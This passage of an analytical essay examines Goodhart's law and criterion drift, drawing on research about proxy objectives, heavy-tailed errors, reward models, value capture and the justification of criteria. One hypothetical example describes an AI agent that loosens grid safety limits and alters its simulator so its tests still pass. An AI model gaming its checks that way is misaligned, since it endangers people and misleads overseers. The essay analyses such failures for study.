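Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every achievable state that maximizes V has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, so the ideal loss is positive. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then causes harm. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the best achievable state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the value of 4 at (2, 2).

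Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports, because the first theorem supplies nearly all the rest of the argument. But people can judge whether it holds without writing V down, since they only have to say which states are worse than today. For example, the health department's survey ignores deaths among very frail people. Officials could ask whether any rise in the survey score would compensate for abandoning all efforts to prevent those deaths. If they say no, and if preventing those deaths competes with raising the score for the same budget, they should expect maximizing the score to cause harm.

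Neither theorem shows how soon the harm arrives. Both describe where optimization ends, and a department with ordinary powers may stop long before that.

### Giving credit for a means

A criterion can also do harm by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a little credit to a purely instrumental goal. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Under the faulty proxy, waiting at the instrumental goal earns an average of M/20 per step. If the final goal were reachable once in 100 steps, pursuing it would earn M/100 per step (own calculation). An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and never reaches the final goal.

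The health department could make this mistake by giving each goal a few points for every pilot scheme set up under it. Pilots are a step toward longer healthy lives, but a department can launch them every month, while finishing a program takes years. Even with only a few points per pilot, the goal with the most pilots could outscore the goal that adds the most healthy years. The harm from a small scoring error depends partly on how often the agent can gain points from it.

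### Changing the proxy, or stopping in time

Since a fixed proxy eventually fails, one remedy is to keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model this can lead to the best state. At each stage, the robot trades off only two attributes, the ones that affect V most and least relative to their cost, and holds the others constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each affects V, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

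Neth himself suggests a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". We build the best proxy available and start optimizing. If things seem to be getting worse overall, we stop, try to build a better proxy, and begin again. This requires only a sense of whether V is rising or falling. In the example with happiness and beauty, someone with that sense could stop near 6.58 from the first starting point or near 6 from the second. The method doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since V may fall from the beginning.

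The difficulty is noticing when V falls. Effects on V may be delayed, and V may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster. Doctors who prescribed flecainide saw no sign that anything was wrong. The health department can optimize in this way only if it has a fast signal, such as death rates in a pilot scheme. Neth adds that when the optimizer is an AI system, the method also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

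### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Random errors can leave the health department with a useless goal even if it omits nothing in particular. Suppose again that the proxy is the true value plus an error, U = V + X. The damage depends on the errors' *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A normally distributed error that exceeds four standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of also exceeding five. If instead the probability of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to 1/x², an error larger than 4 has a 64% chance of being larger than 5 (own calculations). The normal distribution is *light-tailed*, and a power law such as 1/x² is *heavy-tailed*.

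An option with a very high score U must have a high value V, a large error X, or some of both. If the error is light-tailed, a huge X is so improbable that an option with a very high score usually has a high V too. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and an option with such an error may have any V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens to V for several kinds of error. The table below uses one of their set-ups, in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error X. It gives the average V among the options with the highest U. The three kinds of error have the same standard deviation, about 0.15, and the correlation between U and V before selection is 0.89 in each case. In the power-law column, the probability that the error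 exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−2.5 (own calculations).

| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 1 in 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Best 1 in 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Best 1 in 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With normal errors, stricter selection keeps increasing V, but by less and less. With exponential errors, V soon stops rising, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a *weak* Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, V rises at first and then falls almost back to where it started as selection gets stricter, which they call a *strong* Goodhart's law. The correlation is 0.89 in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

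Heavy-tailed errors are not always harmful, because V may have an even heavier tail. A few options are then enormously better than the rest, and a very high score is good evidence of a very high V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case U becomes an excellent guide to V among the highest-scoring options. The value of startups or scientific ideas may well be distributed like this.

They also offer a rough rule for when to stop. If U and V have correlation ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the best 14%. Safely picking the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from cases with small power-law errors, and it seems too cautious as general advice. In the table, it would rule out keeping less than about half of the options, yet even with heavy-tailed errors, the best 1 in 15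 have a much higher V than the best half could have.

When errors are independent of V, selecting by U can't bring the average V below that of a randomly chosen option. Whatever score the department demands, an option with a higher V is at least as likely to reach it as one with a lower V. So the values in the power-law column fall toward 0.50, the average for a random choice, but never below it. The department would still have done better to select less strictly.

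Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar contrast in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to score well with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings. To limit the effect of errors in the ratings, they penalize the trained model for behaving too differently from the original one. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing this penalty allows the best policy to reach an arbitrarily high true value. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the original model, and the penalty doesn't rule them out. The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean only that training has achieved nothing.

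Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring for those models, but heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere, and future sources of reward may have them.

### When the errors depend on the value

But errors are rarely independent of V. A goal such as free sedatives on demand would have both a large error and a low V, because the same effects of sedatives that would raise the survey score would also damage people's health.

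Dependence between V and X matters little if they are jointly normal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that V keeps rising with U as long as V varies more than X, which ensures that U and V are positively correlated. The correlation fades toward zero among the top-scoring options, but those options still get better as U rises, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. A negative relationship between V and X can even help, because an option that the criterion tends to underrate needs an especially high V to reach the top.

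If the error has heavy tails, its dependence on V can make a criterion harmful rather than just useless. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier for worse options. The highest scores then go to terrible options with enormous errors, and the average V of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A department would not detect this problem by testing its survey for bias and typical error size.

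Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which V is always positive and large errors tend to go with a low V. Stricter selection drives V toward zero. V falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, because a very large error is then an even surer sign of a low V. So heavier tails aren't always worse, and how the error depends on V can matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

A small simulation in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper shows how such errors might arise. A recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows when a user asks for more or less of something, and the user's tastes drift toward whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designers test the algorithm on simulated users whose tastes drift much less than those of real users. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. The best version reached a real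 satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest test score, which the designers would have chosen, reached only 986. The test was reasonably accurate for most versions but badly wrong about that one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization. They argue that because nobody can write V down, nobody can measure the tail of U − V or know in advance at what point optimization will turn harmful. They also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for such systems. The case for caution seems sound, but ignorance of the tail doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models are some evidence that it isn't, though only for the models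 and conditions they tested.

### How much information a safe criterion needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about V a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and does whatever maximizes the expected score.

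They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The first is the value an agent can achieve while knowing nothing about its environment or about V. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent pursues an objective chosen without any information about V. Such an agent would rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary standard, probably with terrible results.

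Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits that a proxy must carry about V to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Take any single outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible; p is the highest such probability. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. On a scale where 1 is the best possible value, let the threshold be t, and let e be the average result of the best arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. Then

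D = t × log₂(t/e) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − e)).

If t = 0.5 and e = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits of information about V (own calculations).

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For the proxy to be safe, its highest-ranked outcome must be good in nearly every group, and ensuring this takes a few bits of information about V for each group.

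Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The agent's designers could forbid both tricks, but not every trick the agent might find. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

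That estimate looks too high, or at least needs another assumption. By their own analysis, D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, and describing an outcome in full may take far more. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its description (own calculation). An estimate of terabytes would be right only if safe outcomes were extremely rare. They may be, since most ways of rearranging the world would kill everyone, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

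The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. People don't judge outcomes this way, since one general rule, such as "avoid deaths", covers a vast number of them. A second theorem allows for clusters of outcomes that share the same value. Marklund and colleagues expect the minimum number of bits to stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow clusters. If a cluster were as broad as "nobody dies in a blackout", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. But the outcomes in such a cluster would not all be equally good, since a world without deadly blackouts can be terrible in other ways.

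A converse result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. The agent balances its proxy score against a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behavior, rather than simply maximizing the proxy. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some degree of optimization pressure, does better than the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that some of the policies that look equally good without the designer's information may turn out better than others.

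So a crude criterion can be useful to a weak optimizer and disastrous for a strong one. The result doesn't show how large the benefit is or how hard to optimize, and an agent that optimized too little would gain almost nothing.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

All three accounts assume that someone optimizes hard for a fixed criterion, but their other conditions differ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model involves no chance. It requires scarce resources and an omitted feature that matters, and harm can occur even if the proxy measures every listed feature perfectly. The results about tails don't require scarcity, but they do require a search wide enough to find very rare errors. The information bound applies to agents that can bring about outcomes their designer did not foresee.

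The health department faces the risk from heavy-tailed errors when it chooses a goal, and it can gauge that risk by checking how far off past forecasts were. If one or two misses were many times larger than the rest, an outstanding score is a reason for suspicion, and the department could shortlist high-scoring goals and use other evidence to choose among them. With power-law errors like those in the table, a random pick from the top-scoring 1 in 15 goals would do better than a search for the top-scoring 1 in 100. If the misses were all of similar size, the department can rely more on the top score, though old forecasts may be a poor guide to a goal unlike any it has tried.

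Omitted features do more damage once the department has adopted a goal and starts moving money toward it. Halving teenage smoking may be an excellent goal if other spending stays the same, but a poor one if it uses up the budget for hip replacements. Before adopting the goal, officials can list what it leaves out and decide how far they would let each item fall. They don't need a formula for V to do this, but it protects only the things they think to list.

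A lack of information is least likely to be the obstacle while the department is choosing from a fixed list. Picking one of 100 goals takes fewer than seven bits (own calculation), and even a crude survey might supply much of that. But the goal "halve teenage smoking" doesn't specify how to achieve it. An ordinary agency will run campaigns and inspect shops, much as the officials expect. A far more capable agent would also consider methods that nobody in the department had imagined, and the wording of the goal might not rule out the worst of them. A goal that is safe to give to the agency may therefore be dangerous to give to the more capable agent, even if the department was right to rank it first.

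## Criteria that change while they are being used

In practice, criteria change while agents optimize for them, but the accounts of harm so far cover only criteria that stay the same. Suppose the health department's officials review ten years of work and notice that they now judge goals differently. They may have learned from particular cases what the old criterion should have been. They may have come to care about the survey score instead of the healthy years it stood for. Or the committee that updates the definition of well-being every year may have made small changes that added up to a large one nobody intended. All of these are examples of *criterion drift*, a change in a criterion's content or application during use, whether for better or worse.

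It matters which of them has happened because the remedies conflict. Freezing the definition would stop the committee from drifting, but it would also stop the officials from learning.

### Finding out what a criterion should say

Developers who build products on language models have far too many outputs to check by hand, so they often write down criteria and have a program or a second model apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers do this and called the changes they saw in the criteria "criteria drift".

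All nine had experience building such products. In the standard task, a model read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known entities from each, with a sentence about each entity and no hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks while thinking aloud. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then picked the check that agreed best with those marks.

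The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they could only work out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every listed entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Even participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria later revised their criteria, and some changed earlier grades.

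Some of these changes look more like learning than others. The rule against hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Both ended up with the same code check, which looked for the hash sign and suited only the second participant. Real outputs showed what the rule had left open. By contrast, the proper-noun rule was clear from the start, and the participants relaxed it after seeing that the model didn't always meet it.

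Relaxing a rule can raise the pass rate a lot. Suppose the model lists three entities per tweet and each has an independent 90% chance of being a proper noun. Then 73% of outputs pass if all three must be proper nouns, and 97% pass if two are enough (own calculation). Anyone who saw only the two pass rates might conclude that the model had improved.

One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Teachers and judges often do the same, usually for good reasons. But perfectly consistent grades may reflect a criterion the grader no longer believes in.

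Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adjusting them to the particular outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different ones. They compare this with courts, which never completely settle their standards because new kinds of cases keep arriving. The comparison is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The participants had first seen the task only minutes earlier, so anyone's criteria would have been unsettled, and the researchers didn't follow them over a longer period.

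### Refining criteria or adapting to the outputs

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's answer. Five language models also wrote criteria.

The criteria drifted, as in the earlier study. They also converged. After reading the answer, the experts, lay users and language models all wrote criteria about features explicitly present in it. The experts also wrote criteria in response to errors in the answer, and the lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone may produce criteria fitted to flawed answers.

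A criterion that someone writes after reading an answer may still be good. A dietitian who reads a meal plan that ignores the patient's kidney disease may realize that her criteria should have covered medical history. But she may also start to demand a shopping list just because this plan included one, and then her standard comes partly from the answer she is judging.

Researchers could test whether people refine their criteria or adapt them to the outputs they see by randomly giving half the graders outputs from one model and half outputs from another, then swapping the sets. If outputs only help people notice what they already cared about, the two groups' criteria should become similar once everyone has seen both sets. If people adapt to what they see, their criteria should still depend on which set they saw first. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, because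 both predict that criteria will change once people see outputs. The health department could run a similar test by having two committees review past projects from different districts in opposite orders.

Current advice is to treat changes in criteria as normal and record them. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, including whether they changed their criteria after tuning the judge and what made them stop tuning. The recommended procedure is to find and fix problems in a small pilot, using both random and difficult cases, before scoring everything. What counts as good enough depends on the task.

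A record of changes to the criteria lets someone apply the old and new versions to the same outputs and find out how much of a rise in scores came from the criteria, though it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. This comparison matters most when a team adjusts the judge and the criteria together. If the team drops every criterion that the judge applies badly, the judge will agree with people more often while measuring less of what they wanted. Chehbouni and colleagues warn against this, saying that an evaluation should be designed around its goal rather than around what the tool can do.

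### When the measure replaces the value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a change that involves no such discovery. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simpler version of those values, usually as a number. Value capture happens when this simpler version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning without the agent adapting it to their situation. The agent may be a person or a group, and may have accepted the change willingly.

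His main example comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, and choosing among them often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants simply tried to get into the "best" school. The schools also changed, but their values may have stayed the same, since a school that slipped quickly lost donations and applicants. The applicants are the clearer case of capture, because most seemed to care about the ranking itself.

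People can use a measure without being captive to it. Someone who wants to feel fitter may aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it hasn't. Nguyen contrasts this with *application capture*, in which people describe their values as before but use the measure to apply them. For example, an academic may still profess a love of truth but judge an article's quality by its citation count.

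Application capture is hard to detect by asking people what they value. Officials whose values had been captured in this way could sincerely say that they wouldn't want a higher survey score at the cost of healthy life, and then go back to approving whichever goal scored highest. A better test would be to check how they decided in past cases where the survey conflicted with other evidence about health.

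Accounting researchers have studied a similar change, surrogation, in experiments. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) recruited 80 online workers to stand in for managers, read a short business case and make decisions about it. Akinyele randomly assigned them to fixed pay or performance pay, and separately to a company culture that valued either stability and accountability or invention and innovation. Everyone received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9.00 in total, depending on their condition and decisions.

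Participants on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. The type of culture made no significant difference and did not significantly change the effect of pay. This is only weak evidence that culture has no effect, because with about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten (own calculation).

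The result for pay may also have another explanation, since people who earn more when a score rises have a reason to pursue it even if they remember what it stands for. They would then resemble the law schools more than the students. But *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Its explanation is that surrogating takes less effort than keeping in mind the difference between the measure and the goal. Nguyen gives a similar example. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life and publishes a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplifies. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, though no concrete reward depended on it.

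Two remedies have some experimental support. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found that managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic aim than when it depended on one. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers also surrogated less when they helped choose the strategy. The health department could therefore reward its officials on several measures and let them help choose the strategy. Neither remedy corrects the measures, however. Officials with five surveys of living people may remember that each is imperfect and still overlook the deaths that all five leave out.

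### Small revisions that add up

A criterion can also change a great deal even if nobody learns anything or forgets what it was for. Suppose a committee revises the department's definition of well-being once a year. Each revision introduces a small random error with variance σ², independent of the others. If the committee always starts from last year's text and never looks further back, the errors add up. After t revisions, the variance of the total error is

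tσ².

After 25 years the variance is 25σ², so the typical error is 5σ, five times the typical error from one revision. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see 25 small changes and may approve them all.

Now suppose that the committee also compares each draft with a fixed reference, such as a set of old cases with agreed verdicts, and moves the draft partway back toward it. Let f be the fraction of the existing error that survives each revision. The new variance is then f² times the old one, plus σ² from the latest revision. It stops growing when these two amounts add up to the variance that was already there, which happens at

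σ² / (1 − f²).

If f is 0.9, the limit is about 5.3σ², and the typical error never exceeds 2.3σ. The table gives the variance in units of σ² (own calculations).

| Revisions | No reference | f = 0.99 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 25 | 25 | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 43.5 | 5.3 |
| Limit | none | 50.3 | 5.3 |

With a pull as weak as f = 0.99, a committee would see hardly any benefit in the first five years, even though the pull eventually stops the error from growing.

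The model assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, but they may not be, because people who have to meet a standard often prefer an easier one. If each revision also relaxes the definition by 0.2σ, 25 revisions without a reference relax it by 5σ, which is as large as the typical random error. After 100 revisions, the total relaxation is 20σ, twice the typical random error. With f = 0.9, the total never exceeds 2σ (own calculations). Comparing the definition with a reference is therefore especially useful when revisions tend in one direction.

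But the reference may itself differ from the true value V by an amount b, in which case the committee will keep returning to a mistaken definition. This does no extra damage if the revisions are pure noise and the committee started from that same definition, because an unanchored committee would start with the same mistake and then wander at random. It does do extra damage when the revisions contain some learning.

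Suppose each revision closes 5% of the gap between the current definition and V. Without a reference, the definition eventually centers on V, but with an error variance of about 10.3σ². If each revision also closes 10% of the gap between the definition and the reference, the variance falls to 3.6σ², but the definition settles around a point two thirds of the way from V to the reference. In the long run, the reference lowers the average squared error if b is less than about 3.9σ and raises it if b is larger (own calculations). A rough reference is therefore better than none in this example, but a bad enough one keeps the committee from learning what it otherwise could from experience.

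The committee can't calculate this threshold, because it doesn't know b. But it can review the reference less often than the definition and require a stronger reason to change it. If V itself changes, as some philosophers believe it can, even a reference that was once correct will have to be revised.

### Is a change of values always a loss?

Someone who wants people to have more healthy years has a reason to resist all drift in that value, because a future self who wanted something else would probably bring about fewer healthy years. This argument works if the present value is the right one. It gives no reason to preserve a proxy for V, and most of the criteria people use to judge goals are proxies.

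Nguyen thinks that values should change through experience, and draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction*. According to Millgram, people find their specific aims by trying them out, rather than by deducing them from an abstract idea of the good. They live with an aim for a while, and whether they feel interested and happy or bored and listless is evidence of whether it fits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of climbing ever harder routes, and it made him miserable. He flourished after he began to look for elegant routes and to climb them with as much control as he could.

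Nguyen had lowered his ambitions when judged by his original standard, much like the developers who went from "all" to "most". If his story is a case of learning, then a relaxed standard isn't enough to show corruption. The reason for the change seems to be what matters. Nguyen had learned something about what climbing could offer him, whereas the developers had learned something about the model from its failures, but perhaps nothing about what a good list of entities should contain.

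Millgram's account is difficult to apply because interest and enjoyment are criteria too, and a measure can produce them. Fitness trackers borrow features from games, and they appeal to people partly because a clear score is satisfying to pursue. Nguyen mentions people who pursue step counts even when it hurts their knees and exhausts their spirit. They can tell from how they feel that something is wrong, but a person who has lost sight of their health and enjoys pursuing the count has no such warning.

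The problem is worse for groups. Nguyen extends the account to groups that have accessible signs of how well they are doing. The health department's most accessible sign is the well-being survey. If officials revise their values based on its results, they will be getting both their target and their evidence that it is a good target from the same survey.

A more radical defense of change is that people have no reason to protect their values, because they would have held different ones in other circumstances. But circumstances shape every value, including any that would replace the present ones, so this argument can't show which values are worth keeping. It also assumes that a value isn't worth protecting if other circumstances would have produced a different one. That assumption is itself a value judgment, and someone who cares about preventing suffering can reject it.

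### Telling learning from corruption

Suppose the department's officials used to value only healthy years, and now believe that feeling well also matters. Their predecessors would probably disapprove, but people who are sure of their values would disapprove of almost any change to them, even an improvement. The present officials approve, but they would also approve if they had simply come to value whatever the survey measures. Neither judgment shows whether the change was an improvement, because each relies on one of the two standards in dispute.

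Asking what caused the change is more informative. Perhaps the officials met people who had lived long lives in constant pain, and concluded that counting years missed something. Or perhaps they grew used to a survey that arrives every year, while good evidence about healthy life takes decades. Such familiarity would have led them to value almost any measure. One test is whether they would now value grip strength for its own sake if the survey had recorded that instead. If so, they probably haven't learned anything about well-being.

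Another sign is whether they can still state the old criterion and describe a case that it got wrong. The developers who disagreed about "#Nike" could point to the outputs that had made them think. Nguyen has heard from people who started wearing a fitness tracker for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten this larger goal. They no longer had the standard they needed to judge the change. If the department kept the old definition and its worked cases on file, it could at least compare the old definition with the new one.

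Both tests have the same weakness. Someone has to decide which causes count as evidence about well-being and which cases the old criterion got wrong, and the officials' judgment may have shifted too. An official who has spent ten years with the survey may sincerely regard a rise in the score as evidence that contentment matters.

As a partial check, the department could show the cases that changed the officials' minds to people who have never worked with the survey, and see whether they reach the same conclusion. If only people who work with the survey find those cases convincing, the department has reason to suspect the survey's influence, but not proof, since experience can also teach people to see what outsiders miss. The outsiders also have their own criteria, which the department would need some reason to trust.

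## What justifies the criteria themselves

Any reason the department has for trusting the outsiders' criteria depends on a further criterion, which also needs a reason. This is the *regress of criteria*. It would arise even if no link in a chain of justification lost any information, because a chain whose last criterion is unjustified may support nothing.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to end the regress or live with it, all of which have to allow for mistaken criteria. The health department's criterion, the average survey score, is mistaken because it counts against programs that keep very frail people alive. The proposals differ in how likely the department is to discover the mistake.

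### Desires about desires

In a 1971 essay on free will, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a certain kind of desire about their own desires sets persons apart. A drug addict may have a *first-order* desire for the drug and a *second-order* desire not to act on that craving. Frankfurt thought the second-order desire shows that the addict sides against the craving.

Suppose an official feels drawn to a program for very frail people but wants to put such sympathies aside and act only on the survey. Her second-order desire rests on the mistaken criterion, while her sympathy happens to be right. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected to giving second-order desires priority. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it has no special authority to settle a conflict with other desires. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that will need the backing of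 a fourth.

Frankfurt had already considered the threat of an endless series in his 1971 essay, where he argued that a person can end it without being arbitrary by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that nobody can close a question just by deciding that it is closed. People also stop asking because they are tired or have lost interest, and this gives no authority to the desire they stopped at.

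Frankfurt later offered a better defense, which is that someone checking a sum can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. But she will also get the same answer every time if her method is faulty. The official could likewise ask herself ten times whether she really wants to follow the survey and say yes each time, even if following it is a mistake. Because she has resolved not to reopen the question, the mistake remains and may be harder to correct.

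Watson separates values from desires. A person's values are the principles and ends she would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. They apply to ways of living rather than to her other desires, so they do not start a series of ever higher-order desires. Piper answers that calling an end defensible does not make it so. Someone whose favorite activity is howling at the moon could calmly describe it as part of a good life. Watson explains why a value has a different role from a craving, but the official may be calm and honest with herself about the survey and still be wrong.

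### Criteria that need no further support

Perhaps some criteria need no further justification. The best argument for this view, *foundationalism*, is that the alternatives look worse. If every criterion needs another to justify it, the chain either never ends or goes round in a circle. There are also plausible candidates, such as the claim that agony is bad for the person in it, which seems more certain than any argument for it.

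Such criteria are hard to recognize. Piper notes that values can become so ingrained that people mistake them for part of the world. An official who has worked with the survey for ten years may find it self-evident that a higher score is better, and feel as sure of this as she does that agony is bad.

If the department treats the survey score as basic, the mistake will also spread. Officials will test any new measure by whether it agrees with the survey. A register of deaths often disagrees, so they will judge it a poor measure and drop the one measure that could have corrected them. If the department instead treats the badness of preventable death as basic, someone will notice the survey's fault the first time they compare its scores with preventable deaths. So the view protects the department only if the department has chosen the right foundation.

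A more cautious foundationalist can say that a basic criterion needs no support at first but can lose its justification if it conflicts with enough other criteria. This avoids dogmatism, but it makes the basic criterion's continued justification depend partly on the others.

### Criteria that support one another

John Rawls made that mutual correction into a general method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgments about particular cases, made calmly and with knowledge of the relevant facts, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, we may revise either. We continue until they fit, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. Every judgment and principle is open to revision, so the method does not need a foundation.

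Its best support is that people seem to justify other rules this way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier argued that we accept a rule of inference because it fits the inferences we find valid, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. This is circular, but the rules and inferences constrain each other, and a bad rule will usually conflict with something else we accept.

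If the survey ranked a program for very frail people below doing nothing, most officials would question the result and discover that dead people drop out of the sample. But Rawls's method also allows them to keep the survey and revise their judgment about the frail patients. They might decide that their sympathy was sentimental, and their views would then fit together equally well. Critics such as Richard Brandt have objected that making beliefs coherent does little to justify them if they had no credibility at the start.

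Mutual adjustment can also spread an error. Suppose the department scores a goal by five criteria on the same scale. Four give the right score, and the survey's score is 10 points too low. If officials adjust each criterion toward the average until they all agree, every score will be 2 points too low. If they give the survey twice as much weight as each of the others, every score will be 3.3 points too low (own calculations). Both results are better than relying on the survey alone, but the adjustment removes the disagreement that might have led someone to discover the survey's error.

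Rawls's fuller version of the method also requires people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them. This makes it harder to settle on a set of views just because they fit together. An official who has to answer the view that every death matters equally is more likely to notice whom the survey leaves out. But she still has to use her existing criteria to decide which rivals deserve an answer.

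### Testing an end by pursuing it

The pragmatist John Dewey thought it was a mistake to try to justify an end before acting on it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguished *prizing* something (holding it dear) from *appraising* it (judging its worth in relation to other things). He treated an end as a kind of hypothesis, which we test by pursuing it and finding out what it takes to reach and what else happens as a result.

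Dewey illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover that roasted pig is delicious, and people start building houses and burning them down to get more of it. This is absurd only because they destroy a house each time they want pork. Someone who valued the pork entirely apart from the means of getting it would have no reason to object.

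Dewey's approach is attractive because it takes in facts that nobody thought to put on a list. Cardiologists in the trial of heart drugs gave the drugs, counted the deaths, and learned that suppressing extra beats was a bad criterion. If the health department pursued the survey score for three years and then looked at everything that had changed, it might find closed wards and more deaths.

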